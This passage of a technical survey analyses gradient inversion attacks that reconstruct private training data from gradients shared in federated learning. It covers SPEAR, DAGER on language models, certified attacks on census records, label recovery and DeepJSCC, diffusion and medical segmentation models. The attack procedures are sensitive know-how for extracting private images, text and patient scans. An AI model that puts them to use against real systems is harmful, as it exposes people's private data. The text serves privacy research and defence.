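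The equations outnumber the unknowns nine to one but still don't determine the images. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the images and the columns of a matrix $\Delta$ are their error signals, then, up to a constant factor, the weight gradient is $\Delta X$ and the bias gradient is the sum of the columns of $\Delta$. For any invertible 20 by 20 matrix $M$ whose rows each sum to 1, replacing $\Delta$ with $\Delta M$ and $X$ with $M^{-1}X$ leaves both gradients unchanged. The choice of $M$ has 380 degrees of freedom, and the attacker needs more information to determine them.

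### Separating the examples by rank and sparsity

The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows. Each image adds one product $\delta x^\top$, which has rank 1, so a batch of 20 gives a gradient of rank at most 20, however large the layer is. The attacker can usually infer the batch size from the rank. The rows of the gradient also span the same 20-dimensional space as the images, so each image is a weighted sum of 20 patterns that the attacker can compute.

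Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, find the right mixtures with the help of ReLU units. A ReLU that is off for an image passes no error signal back for it, and in an untrained network about half of the entries of $\Delta$ are therefore exactly zero. For a batch of 20, the attack works as follows:

1. Factor the weight gradient into a tall matrix $L$ with 20 columns and a wide matrix $R$ with 20 rows. The true error signals are $\Delta = LQ$ and the images are $X = Q^{-1}R$, for one unknown 20 by 20 matrix $Q$.
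2. Pick 19 neurons at random and compute the direction $q$ for which $Lq$ is zero at all of them. If those 19 neurons happened to be off for the same image, $q$ is that image's column of $Q$, up to scale.
3. Look at $Lq$ for the remaining neurons. For a correct column about half the entries are zero, while a wrong guess mixes several columns and has far fewer zeros. Discard the wrong guesses.
4. After finding 20 good columns, use the bias gradient to fix their scales and compute the images.
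5. Run the images through the layer and check that each neuron is on exactly where its recovered error signal is non-zero.

A random choice in step 2 succeeds about once in 26,000 attempts, and each additional image nearly halves that chance. On batches of 20 ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, SPEAR reached a PSNR of 124 dB, so its reconstructions differed from the originals only by rounding error. The cosine-distance attack of Geiping and colleagues reached 19.6 dB, even though it had the labels. But the number of guesses SPEAR needs grows exponentially with batch size. In a network with 200 neurons per layer and with a limit of two billion guesses, Dimitrov and colleagues recovered 99 per cent of batches of 20 but only 63 per cent of batches of 24.

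In *SPEAR++*, Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) replace the guessing with optimisation. They start from a random direction $q$ of length 1 and adjust it to reduce the sum of the absolute values in $Lq$, a standard substitute for counting non-zero entries. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning. The table gives the share of batches of small photographs that they recovered almost exactly.

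| Neurons per layer | Images in batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

A simpler optimiser did worse in nearly every other setting but recovered 77 per cent of the batches of 210 images. For each layer width, recovery collapses beyond a certain batch size, and this limit grows slightly less than proportionally with width. Wide layers leak more because they have more neurons whose zeros the attacker can use to tell the images apart.

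Both attacks need exact zeros, which leaky ReLU units don't produce because they pass on a small fraction of a negative input. For networks with these units, *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* keeps the search of Geiping and colleagues and adds a penalty when the input to a layer strays outside the space that the gradient reveals. On a three-layer fully connected network with leaky ReLUs, this improved LPIPS from 0.406 to 0.092 for batches of 128 small photographs. With ordinary ReLUs, LPIPS improved only from 0.726 to 0.664, because the sparsity that helps the other two attacks left at most ten neurons active in the second layer, too few to reveal the space.

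### Testing words against the gradient

Text, unlike images, is built from a finite list of tokens (words or word fragments), so an attacker can test each one against the gradient. A transformer language model multiplies each token's embedding by several weight matrices in a step called self-attention. The gradient of such a matrix is again a sum of products, one per token. As long as the batch contains fewer tokens than an embedding has entries, the gradient spans only part of the embedding space. The embeddings of the private tokens lie inside that part, while those of other tokens almost never do.

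*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) turns this into an exact attack by testing every vocabulary entry at every position. One batch for GPT-2, which has 768 numbers per embedding, held 32 sentences with 391 tokens in total. The first test cut the candidates for the opening token from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and a second test, on the next layer's gradient, found the correct 32. GPT-2 processes each token using only the tokens before it, so the attacker can extend each sentence one token at a time and keep only the extensions that pass.

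As the algebra predicts, DAGER fails when a batch contains too many tokens for the model's embedding size. On film reviews, it recovered 98 per cent of the words from GPT-2 for batches of 32 but about 3 per cent for batches of 64. LLaMa-2, which has 4,096 numbers per embedding, still leaked over 98 per cent at a batch size of 128. BERT is harder to attack because every token's representation depends on the whole sentence, so DAGER cannot rebuild sentences step by step. It recovered single film reviews perfectly from BERT but only 37 per cent of the words in batches of eight.

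### An attack that certifies its results

A malicious server can separate the records by choosing the weights. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, attack a fully connected ReLU network whose first-layer neurons all receive the same weights $w$ but different biases. Each neuron then responds only to records whose score $w \cdot x$ exceeds its threshold. The server also sets the later layers so that each of these neurons affects the output by a fixed factor. After correcting for this factor, the server subtracts one neuron's gradient from that of the neuron with the next threshold. The contributions of records that activate both neurons cancel, leaving only those of records with scores between the two thresholds. If there is only one such record, dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients recovers it exactly.

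It is hard for the server to know whether an interval holds only one record. To check, in the next round it cuts the interval into thinner slices and draws new random weights for the last layer, which changes every record's error signal. If no slice holds more than one record, the old difference is a weighted sum of the new ones. If two records still share a slice, they mix in new proportions, and the old difference almost surely can't be rebuilt from the new ones. This test requires the records in the interval to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

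Diana and colleagues tried the attack on a party that computed each gradient over all of its 2,048 census income records. They recovered every record within 11 rounds and had certified them all by round 12. The best earlier attack took 20 rounds, even when the attacker knew how close together the records' scores were. After four rounds, that earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records, mixed with about 430 false ones that the attacker could not identify. Certification matters most for records like these, since nobody can tell by looking whether a row of numbers is genuine. SPEAR also checks its own results, but it needs a batch smaller than the number of values in each input, which rules out large batches of records with few columns.

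### A proof for wide, untrained networks

Jeon and colleagues conjectured that a gradient alone cannot identify the data without prior knowledge. Wang, Lee and Lei (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, prove the opposite for a class of fully connected networks. Their basic case has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and a single output, $f(x) = \sum_j a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. With squared loss, the gradient for the output weight $a_j$ is, up to a constant,

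$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{B} r_i\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the prediction error on example $i$. Each neuron thus provides one measurement of the whole batch along its own direction $w_j$. All the output weights equal $1/m$ and the directions are random. If the layer is wide enough, the prediction errors hardly depend on any one direction, and a suitable weighted sum of the measurements comes close to

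$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{B} c_i\; x_i \otimes x_i \otimes x_i$$

For every triple of pixels, this three-way array holds the sum over the batch of the product of the three pixel values, weighted by a constant $c_i$ for each image. If the images are linearly independent, the array splits into images in only one way, and a known algorithm finds the split. An array of pairwise products would split in many ways, as the gradient matrix did above.

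The hidden layer must have at least about as many units as the input has entries, and more for larger batches. The result covers common activation functions, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. It also holds for untrained networks, so the leakage does not depend on memorisation. For deeper ReLU networks, the main construction assumes a malicious server that chooses weights to carry the input unchanged to the last hidden layer. Wang and colleagues also treat randomly initialised sigmoid and tanh networks, which an eavesdropper could attack. The proof does not cover convolutional layers, so it does not contradict the experiments in which attacks on deep image networks needed a prior.

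### Why more equations than unknowns may not be enough

A gradient must have at least $B(d+1)$ entries to identify $B$ examples, each with $d$ input values and a target. Modern networks easily meet this condition, but meeting it does not guarantee that the gradient identifies the examples.

Some gradient entries may be redundant. In a two-layer network without activation functions, $f(x) = a^\top W x$, the gradient for $W$ is $a s^\top$ and the gradient for $a$ is $W s$, where $s = \sum_i r_i x_i$. With 100 hidden neurons and 3,072 inputs, all 307,300 gradient entries depend on the data only through the 3,072 numbers in $s$. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) derives the same limitation for an attacker who has the final trained weights of such a network instead of a gradient, because the equations determine only one weighted sum of the training examples, not the individual examples.

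Even when the gradient determines the image, recovering the image may be infeasible. Wang and colleagues point out that the general problem is NP-complete for a single example, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their proof avoids this difficulty by restricting the network's weights.

The answer may also be too sensitive to small errors. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*, study how an error $\varepsilon$ in the observed gradient affects the reconstruction. Let $J$ be the table of rates at which each gradient entry changes with each pixel. For small errors, the distance between the reconstruction and the true image $x$ is approximately

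$$\lVert \hat x - x \rVert \approx \lVert (JJ^\top)^{-1} J\, \varepsilon \rVert$$

If changing one pixel from black to white moves the gradient by only 0.001, in a direction that no other pixel affects, then a gradient error of 0.001 in that direction is enough to turn the reconstructed pixel from black to white. Extra equations help only if they are sensitive to the pixels that barely affect the other equations.

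The formula assumes an ideal attacker for whom exactly one image fits each gradient. It also requires $JJ^\top$ to be invertible, but Zhang and colleagues note that this matrix is often close to singular in deep networks, so some changes to the image barely affect the gradient. Because $J$ depends on the image, the same amount of noise protects some images better than others.

### Shared weights in convolutional layers

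A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, so each weight multiplies many pixels in turn. Its gradient adds up the contributions from every position $p$:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k} = \sum_p \delta_p\, x_{p+k}$$

In a convolutional layer, the bias gradient is the sum of the error signals over all positions. A single image therefore behaves like a batch of overlapping patches, and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns a mixture of patches. The gradient also provides fewer equations for recovering the pixels. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 pixel values, a first layer with 16 filters of 5 by 5 pixels has 1,216 gradient entries, compared with 49,168 for a fully connected layer with 16 outputs.

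Chen and Campbell build on an earlier attack, R-GAP, that makes up for some of the missing equations. If the attacker has already recovered the next layer's input, undoing the activation function gives the current layer's output $z$. The layer's input $x$ then has to satisfy two sets of linear equations:

$$W x + b = z, \qquad D x = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}$$

Here $W$ is the convolution written out as one large matrix, and $D$ arranges the error signals so that $Dx$ gives the weight gradient. The attacker solves both sets of equations together for $x$, then moves back one layer. If the rank of the combined equations is less than the number of entries in $x$, many inputs fit equally well. R-GAP picks the smallest of them, whereas Chen and Campbell use gradient matching to choose a better one. Any error carries over to the earlier layers. Chen and Campbell score a network's security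 by how far each layer falls short of full rank, weighted by the layer's position.

Their analysis assumes one image per gradient, a known label, activation functions that the attacker can invert piece by piece, and no pooling layers. They tested networks of only two to four layers, so the analysis is more useful for understanding where leakage comes from than for estimating how much a large model leaks.

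Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, avoid inverting the activation function, which is impossible when a ReLU outputs zero. The slope of a common activation function can be calculated from its output alone, so they can pass the error signal back through the layer and rely on the second set of equations. In some layers they needed fewer than 5 per cent of the equations that earlier researchers had thought necessary.

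### Which encoders expose their inputs

The division doesn't work directly on any layer of a DeepJSCC model made only of convolutional layers. Layer-by-layer attacks also lack their usual starting point. Chen and Campbell start with a known label and a fully connected last layer, and Eltaras and colleagues start by dividing the gradients of the first fully connected layer. In DeepJSCC, the target is the private image itself, which the attacker doesn't have. Because the model compresses the image, at least one layer must output fewer numbers than it receives, and that layer's equations, $Wx + b = z$, can't determine its input by themselves. These points, which follow from work on classifiers, rule out a shortcut but not gradient matching.

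If an encoder has a fully connected layer deeper in the network, an attacker can recover the features entering that layer. Dimitrov and colleagues did this with VGG16, a convolutional classifier that ends in fully connected layers. For batches of 16 ImageNet photographs, the recovered features had a cosine similarity of 0.984 with the true ones. Searching for images with those features gave a perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.362, compared with 0.562 for gradient matching alone.

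Transformer encoders for images are more vulnerable because they cut the image into patches and apply the same linear layer to each. A single image is therefore a batch of patches, and the rank argument applies to patches instead of images. DAGER's word test does not work here because pixel values are continuous, so there is no list of possible patches to try.

Many image transformers also add a trainable vector to each patch to mark its position, which can restore the exact solution. When the gradient comes from a single image, the gradient of each position vector equals the error signal of the patch at that position. The attacker then knows every column of $\Delta$ and can solve $\Delta X = \partial \ell / \partial W$ for the patches. The solution is unique if the error signals are linearly independent, which requires each signal to have at least as many entries as there are patches. A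 model that cuts a 32 by 32 image into 64 patches and represents each with 384 numbers meets this size requirement.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* shows how much position vectors matter. When low-rank adaptation freezes the patch layer and position vectors in its vision transformers, images with shuffled patches produce nearly the same gradient as the original. Jeon and colleagues' two-stage GAN search gained about 10 dB on small photographs when the server specified an architecture with trainable position vectors in the later layers. A transformer-based DeepJSCC model would allow the exact solution only if it trained both its patch layer and its position vectors and a party sent the gradient of one image at a time.

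## What changes when the model outputs an image instead of a class?

An attacker needs a dummy target as well as a dummy input to compute a dummy gradient. For a classifier, the target is a short list of probabilities, which the attacker can often read from the gradient before starting the search. For DeepJSCC, the target is an image with as many values as the input. Researchers have studied image-sized targets far less. Valadi and colleagues, who first tested these attacks on object detectors, note that attacks on vision models have focused almost exclusively on classification.

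### Reading a class label from signs

Zhu and colleagues optimised the dummy image and the dummy label together, but this search often ends at the wrong label. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that an attacker with the gradient of a single example does not need to search for the label.

A classifier produces one score $u_i$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i = e^{u_i} / \sum_j e^{u_j}$. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class $c$:

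$$\ell = -\log p_c = -u_c + \log \sum_j e^{u_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to each score gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i = c \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the derivative is negative for the correct class and positive for every other class.

Parties share the gradient of the last layer's weights, not these derivatives. If $a$ is the list of features entering that layer, the weights for class $i$ have the gradient $(\partial \ell / \partial u_i)\, a$. ReLU and sigmoid units never output negative features, so only the correct class has a row of weights with a negative gradient. If a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first is correct, the gradient's three rows are $-0.8a$, $0.5a$ and $0.3a$. When features can be negative, the attacker looks for the gradient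 row that points in the opposite direction to all the others, which works for three or more classes.

Zhao and colleagues tested the rule 1,000 times on each of three image collections, using untrained LeNet networks, and it found the correct label every time. Optimising the label together with the image found it in 89.9 per cent of runs on handwritten digits, 83.3 per cent on photographs from 100 classes, and 79.1 per cent on faces of 5,749 people. Knowing the label also speeds up the search for the image. In one example with a face, the attack needed 90 iterations to reach a quality that the joint search reached after 200.

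The rule applies to any architecture at any stage of training. Its main restrictions are that the attacker needs a separate gradient for each example and that the target must give one class a probability of exactly 1.

### Labels that are not all or nothing

Many classifiers train on softer targets. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the correct class to the others, and mixup blends two images and their labels. The derivative for class $i$ is then $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is the target probability. If the correct class has a target probability of 0.9 and the network predicts 0.95, the derivative is $+0.05$ and the sign rule fails.

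*Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Liang and He, 2024) shows how an attacker can recover the features and label even when the last layer has no biases. Each row of that layer's gradient is a multiple of the same features, so the attacker multiplies one row by a guessed number $\lambda$ and treats the result as the features. Running them through the layer gives the probabilities, and comparing the rows gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Subtracting these derivatives from the probabilities gives a candidate label.

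Many values of $\lambda$ give a valid label. The entries sum to 1 for every $\lambda$, and in one example all values from $-2.00$ to $-1.33$ gave labels with no negative entries. All these labels produce exactly the same gradient, so the attacker has to know something else about the labels to pick the right one. Label smoothing makes all entries except the largest equal, so Wang, Liang and He choose the $\lambda$ that brings those entries closest to equality. With a ResNet-50, this recovered at least 99 per cent of smoothed labels on each of three image collections.

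### Squared error and the last layer

DeepJSCC compares its output $\hat x$ with a target image $y$. With a loss of half the squared error, the derivative with respect to output pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat x_i} = \hat x_i - y_i$$

A negative gradient at an output pixel means the target pixel is brighter than the output pixel, and a positive one means it is darker. Any number of pixels can have either sign, so the signs don't identify a single entry the way they identify the correct class under cross-entropy. Even with all the signs, the attacker would learn only which pixels of an unknown output are too dark or too bright.

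The sizes of these derivatives can reveal much more. Suppose that the decoder ends in a fully connected layer with biases, and that the gradient comes from one image. An attacker can then compute the target directly:

1. Read the error $\hat x - y$ for every pixel from the bias gradient.
2. Divide one row of the weight gradient by its bias entry to get the features entering the layer.
3. Run those features through the layer, whose weights are known, to get $\hat x$.
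4. Subtract the error from $\hat x$ to get $y$.

This kind of calculation yields the private image, rather than a class label, when the model learns to reproduce its input. The attacker doesn't need any gradient from the encoder, so withholding the encoder's gradients would not prevent the leak.

DeepJSCC usually uses convolutional decoders, which prevent this calculation because each bias gradient sums the errors over a whole output channel. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, the attacker therefore gets three sums instead of 3,072 separate errors.

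Diana and colleagues use a related method to recover continuous targets, but they study tabular data and a malicious server. After their attack has recovered a census record, it searches for the income that would produce the observed bias gradient. With squared error, the derivative changes steadily with the candidate income, so exactly one income fits. The recovered income is new information because the input record doesn't include it. In DeepJSCC, the target is the same as the input, but an attacker who recovered both separately could compare them to check the result.

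### Free, tied and separate targets

When direct calculation fails, the attacker has to search, and the search depends on how they treat the dummy output. A free dummy output is a second image that the attacker adjusts independently of the dummy input, as in the 2019 algorithm. A tied dummy output always equals the dummy input, $y' = x'$. A separate target is an image-sized object that the input does not determine, such as a segmentation mask marking the pixels that belong to an organ.

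The table counts the values that an attacker must find for one colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

| Model and dummy output | Unknown values |
|---|---|
| Classifier, label already known | 3,072 |
| DeepJSCC, free output | 6,144 |
| DeepJSCC, tied output | 3,072 |
| Segmentation model, unknown mask with one label per pixel | 4,096 |
| Segmentation model, known mask | 3,072 |

The attacker can tie the output without any knowledge of the private image, because the loss function already specifies that the target is the input. The search changes slightly, since moving the dummy input now also moves the target. If $g'$ is the dummy gradient and $g$ the observed one, the squared distance $D$ between them changes with $x'$ as

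$$\nabla_{x'} D = 2\left(\frac{\partial g'}{\partial x'} + \frac{\partial g'}{\partial y'}\right)^{\!\top}(g' - g)$$

An attack written for a classifier with a known label includes only the first term in the brackets.

### An example with two pixels

An invented example shows why tying the output matters. The input is a two-pixel image, $x = (0.6, 0.2)$. The encoder has weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ and compresses the image to one number, $s = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. The decoder has weights $(1, 0)$ and outputs $\hat x = (0.4, 0)$. There are no biases or channel noise, and the loss is half the squared error.

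The error is $\hat x - x = (-0.2, -0.2)$. The decoder gradient is this error times the latent number:

$$0.4 \times (-0.2, -0.2) = (-0.08, -0.08)$$

To get the encoder gradient, the error passes back through the decoder weights, which gives $1 \times (-0.2) + 0 \times (-0.2) = -0.2$, and then multiplies the input:

$$-0.2 \times (0.6, 0.2) = (-0.12, -0.04)$$

The attacker observes these four numbers. With a free output there are also four unknowns, two pixels in $x'$ and two in $y'$. The encoder gradient is a multiple of the input, so the input must have the form $x' = t\,(3, 1)$ for some number $t$. Its latent number is $2t$ and its output is $(2t, 0)$. To match the decoder gradient, both errors must equal $-0.08/2t = -0.04/t$, which gives

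$$y' = \left(2t + \frac{0.04}{t},\; \frac{0.04}{t}\right)$$

The encoder gradient is then $-0.04/t \times t\,(3,1) = (-0.12, -0.04)$, as observed. Every non-zero $t$ therefore gives an exact match. Three of these matches are:

| $t$ | Dummy input | Dummy output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 0.2 | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.2) |
| 0.3 | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.73, 0.13) |

Requiring all pixels to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't settle the matter, since every $t$ from about 0.044 to 0.333 meets that requirement.

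Tying the dummy output to the dummy input makes the true image the only valid solution. Setting $y' = x'$ requires $2t + 0.04/t = 3t$ and $0.04/t = t$, and both equations reduce to $t^2 = 0.04$. The solutions $t = 0.2$ and $t = -0.2$ correspond to the true image and its negative. Pixel values can't be negative, which rules out the second.

If the encoder had a bias, the attacker could recover the input even with a free output, by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. Biases on the decoder's two outputs would also be enough, by the last-layer calculation described above.

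### The same ambiguity in deeper networks

The ambiguity also occurs in large, nonlinear models. If an attacker multiplies the input of a ReLU network without biases by a positive number $c$, every feature is multiplied by $c$ and the same units stay on, whatever the network's depth. If the attacker also chooses the free target so that the output error is divided by $c$, every error signal inside the network is divided by $c$ too. Each weight gradient is a sum of products of a feature and an error signal, so the two changes cancel. The gradient therefore doesn't determine $c$, even if the network has millions of weights. The softened labels above leave one scale undetermined for a similar reason.

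DeepJSCC's power-rescaling layer changes the form of the ambiguity. If the encoder has ReLU units and no biases, multiplying the input by any positive $c$ leaves the transmitted vector and the decoder's output unchanged, so the true image $x$ is still the right target. In the encoder, features grow by a factor of $c$ while error signals shrink by the same factor, so the gradient is also unchanged. The pair $x' = cx$, $y' = x$ therefore matches the observed gradient for every positive $c$. The dummy output is already the private image, and the dummy input is the same image at the wrong brightness. Requiring the two to be equal forces $c = 1$.

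Tying the output removes these ambiguities, but a deep network may have others. It also fails when the model reproduces images perfectly, because the error and the whole gradient are then zero for all of them, and the attacker can't tell them apart. Compression makes perfect reproduction unlikely for most images, but the errors will still be small if the model reproduces its training images well.

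### Constraining the input, latent vector and output together

Meng and colleagues propose a broader constraint in their survey of secure semantic communication. They note that the dummy output is as large as the dummy input in DeepJSCC, and suggest that the attacker model how the original information $x'$, the latent vector $s'$ and the reconstructed information $y'$ relate to one another. They call this relationship $f$ and write the attack as

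$$\min\; \lVert \nabla W' - \nabla W \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x', s', y' \sim f(x', s', y')$$

They argue that the constraint narrows and simplifies the search, so joint training of DeepJSCC may lead to "deeper and easier" leakage. They say the modelling of semantic communication systems is still at an early stage, and they do not define $f$ or test the attack.

The proposal's value depends on what $f$ contains. If $f$ only specifies that $s'$ is the encoder's output for $x'$, it adds nothing, because gradient matching already runs the dummy input through the encoder. Meng and colleagues describe $y'$ as the information that the decoder outputs, but in gradient matching the dummy output is the target that the loss compares with the decoder's output. If the attacker set this target equal to the decoder's output, the error would always be zero and the dummy gradient could never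 match a non-zero one. The useful constraint is that the target equals the input, which follows from the loss and doesn't require a model of $f$.

A constraint on the latent vector could still help if it drew on outside knowledge, such as which latent vectors real photographs produce. The closest experimental evidence comes from classifiers. In *Beyond Gradients* (Usynin, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2022), the attacker is a participant who already has images of the victim's class and uses one of them as a guide. The attack runs this image and the dummy image through the shared network and penalises differences between their internal features. It also penalises differences in how strongly pairs of features occur together, which is a common measure of an image's style.

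Usynin and colleagues found that adding these penalties worked better than matching gradients alone. With equal weights on the gradient and feature terms, feature matching helped in every setting, but it did little for images that gradient matching had failed to reconstruct. At equal weights, the feature term was about ten times as large as the gradient term on several networks, so they tried different weights by hand. Their result suggests that constraints on internal features can guide a search. But these constraints come from similar images that the attacker owns, so the result doesn't show that the relationship between input, latent vector and output makes DeepJSCC leak more.

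Leakage is clearly "deeper" in one sense, because any method that recovers the target recovers a whole image instead of a label. This matters most for a decoder with a fully connected last layer, where the image can be calculated directly.

The claim that DeepJSCC is easier to attack than a classifier has weaker support. With one image, tying the dummy output to the dummy image leaves as many unknown values as attacking a classifier whose label the attacker has read from the gradient's signs. With a batch, DeepJSCC does give the attacker an advantage because every image is its own target. Against a classifier, the attacker must work out which labels the batch contains and match them to the dummy images. But DeepJSCC's compressed latent vector and convolutional output layer rule out some exact calculations that work on classifiers. Without an experiment comparing a DeepJSCC model with a classifier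 of similar size, there is no good reason to expect attacks on DeepJSCC to be easier overall.

### Predicting noise instead of the image

Diffusion models provide a test of gradient matching with an image-sized target under squared error. During training, a party mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in proportions that depend on a step number $t$, and the network learns to predict the noise:

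$$\ell = \left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon,\; t\right) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains. The target has the same size as the image but is independent of it, so the attacker can't compute one from the other.

*Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) first considers a server that chooses the noise and the step number and sends them to the parties, so the attacker knows the target exactly. The attack, GIDM, first searches for an image that the shared diffusion model can generate and whose gradient is close to the observed one, then adjusts the pixels directly. The table compares GIDM with the 2019 attack on single images of 128 by 128 pixels.

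| Attack | MSE, faces | SSIM, faces | MSE, bedrooms | SSIM, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 attack, adapted | 0.0159 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| GIDM, first stage only | 0.0060 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| GIDM, both stages | 0.0007 | 0.91 | 0.00007 | 0.99 |

Huang and colleagues also report PSNRs of 79 dB for faces and 90 dB for bedrooms. These figures seem to combine a peak pixel value of 255 with errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the same scale for both gives about 31 and 41 dB, which still indicates very close reconstructions.

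The image generated in the first stage differed from the original in details such as hair and background, and adjusting the pixels in the second stage corrected many of them. The second stage matches the gradient without the generator, so the generator alone can't explain the final accuracy. Knowing the target wasn't enough either, since the adapted 2019 attack recovered little more than the right colours.

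When the parties drew the noise themselves and kept it secret, an extended attack recovered only images of 32 by 32 pixels, with an SSIM of 0.54. The hidden noise is also mixed into the network's input, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the target.

### Attacking medical segmentation models

The problem of an unknown separate target arises most directly in segmentation models. In *Differentially private federated deep learning for multi-site medical image segmentation*, Ziller, Usynin and colleagues (2021) describe their attack on such models as the first to succeed. They simulated three hospitals with equal numbers of patients, which jointly trained a network to outline the liver in CT scans, coordinated by a central server. They used four networks, all similar to U-Net, a standard design in which an encoder shrinks the scan and a decoder expands it again into a mask. All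 four had first been trained on pancreas scans.

An honest-but-curious attacker captures a hospital's update and matches it using Geiping and colleagues' cosine distance. The search stops when the loss starts to diverge or the iterations run out. In the main version, the attacker also has the victim's true segmentation mask and keeps it as the target.

The attack could produce a suitable reconstruction from a random starting mask on smaller networks, but it failed on more complex ones without the true mask. Ziller and colleagues name VGG11 and MoNet among the larger models that needed the true mask, but MoNet has by far the fewest parameters of the four models. It requires more computation per scan than the MobileNet and ResNet versions, as the table shows, so the number of operations may predict the attack's difficulty better than the number of parameters. The Dice score is twice the area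 shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the sum of their areas.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Operations per scan (billions) | Dice, no added privacy | Dice, strongest privacy setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoNet | 0.39 | 6.11 | 94.5% | 82.8% |
| MobileNet V2 | 6.63 | 3.37 | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 14.32 | 5.32 | 94.6% | Training failed |
| VGG11 | 18.26 | 14.45 | 95.1% | 90.3% |

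The sign rule doesn't provide the missing mask. A mask has a class label for every pixel, but a convolutional last layer uses the same weights at every position and sums the gradients from all positions, so the signs from different pixels mix. Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, knew of no method for recovering labels from the gradients of a segmentation model. They too gave their attacker the true masks. An attacker on DeepJSCC has no separate label to recover, because the target is the input image.

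Ziller and colleagues present images showing that some scans can be reconstructed in full when no defence is used. They found that complex architectures hindered the attack more than earlier work on classifiers had suggested, and they left large batches to future work.

Jiang and colleagues obtained much poorer reconstructions of prostate MRI scans, even though the attacker had the masks and the parties, which trained in batches of 4 to 16, used no defence. Pixel search reached a PSNR of 12.2 dB and an SSIM of 0.09, and a search with a GAN reached 13.2 dB and 0.10. For comparison, a plain grey rectangle would score a PSNR of about 12 dB against a scan whose pixel values have a standard deviation of a quarter of the full range. Knowing the masks therefore doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction, although the two studies differ in their scans, networks and batch sizes.

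Ziller and colleagues then repeated their attack on models trained with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change what a party releases. Each hospital capped the length of each image's gradient, averaged the gradients, and added Gaussian noise. For all four architectures, the reconstructions contained no usable information.

The strongest of three privacy settings lowered the Dice score by about 5 percentage points for the VGG11 version and about 12 for MoNet. The ResNet version failed to train at any of the three settings. The privacy limit applied to individual images, so a patient who contributed several images had weaker protection.

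However, Ziller and colleagues showed the attack failing with noise of 2.0 times the maximum gradient length, but measured Dice scores with noise of only 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 times that length. Their experiment therefore shows that enough noise stops this attack, but not that the attack fails at these lower noise levels.

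## Does the channel noise inside DeepJSCC hide the training images?

DeepJSCC trains with a noisy channel between its encoder and decoder, so the gradient depends on random numbers as well as on the image. Kurka and Gündüz (2020), in *Bandwidth-Agile Image Transmission with Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, describe a simulated channel that draws new random values every time it runs. An attacker who sees only the gradient doesn't know these values, so even the true image will generally fail to reproduce the observed gradient. Experiments on other models with hidden randomness suggest that this stops ordinary gradient matching, but they also show that an attacker can sometimes overcome it by searching for the random values or leaving out the gradients that those values disturb most.

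### Where the noise enters the gradient

On each training pass, a fading channel draws a random gain $h$ as well as the noise $n$. In *Differential Privacy in Feature Reconstruction Aided Federated Learning for Agent's Semantic Communication* (2026), the receiver divides by this gain, so the decoder gets $z + n/h$, where $z$ is the latent vector. A weak channel, with a small $h$, amplifies the noise. Under the standard Rayleigh fading model, about 1 per cent of draws raise the noise power more than a hundredfold.

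The noise affects the gradient in two ways. It corrupts the vector that enters the decoder's first layer, and that layer's weight gradient is a product of this vector and the error signal. It also changes the output image, which changes the error signal in every layer of the encoder and decoder. But the features inside the encoder stay clean, because the encoder processes the image before the channel adds noise.

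Error correction removes any noise on the separate link to the server, so the server receives an exact copy of the gradient, which the simulated noise has already changed.

Channel noise also differs from noise that a party adds to its finished gradient as a defence. Independent noise on every gradient entry adds one unknown per entry, so the attacker can't solve for it. Channel noise adds only one unknown for each value in the latent vector. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels compressed to 512 complex numbers, the attacker must find 1,024 noise values in addition to the 3,072 pixel values.

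### The two-pixel example with noise

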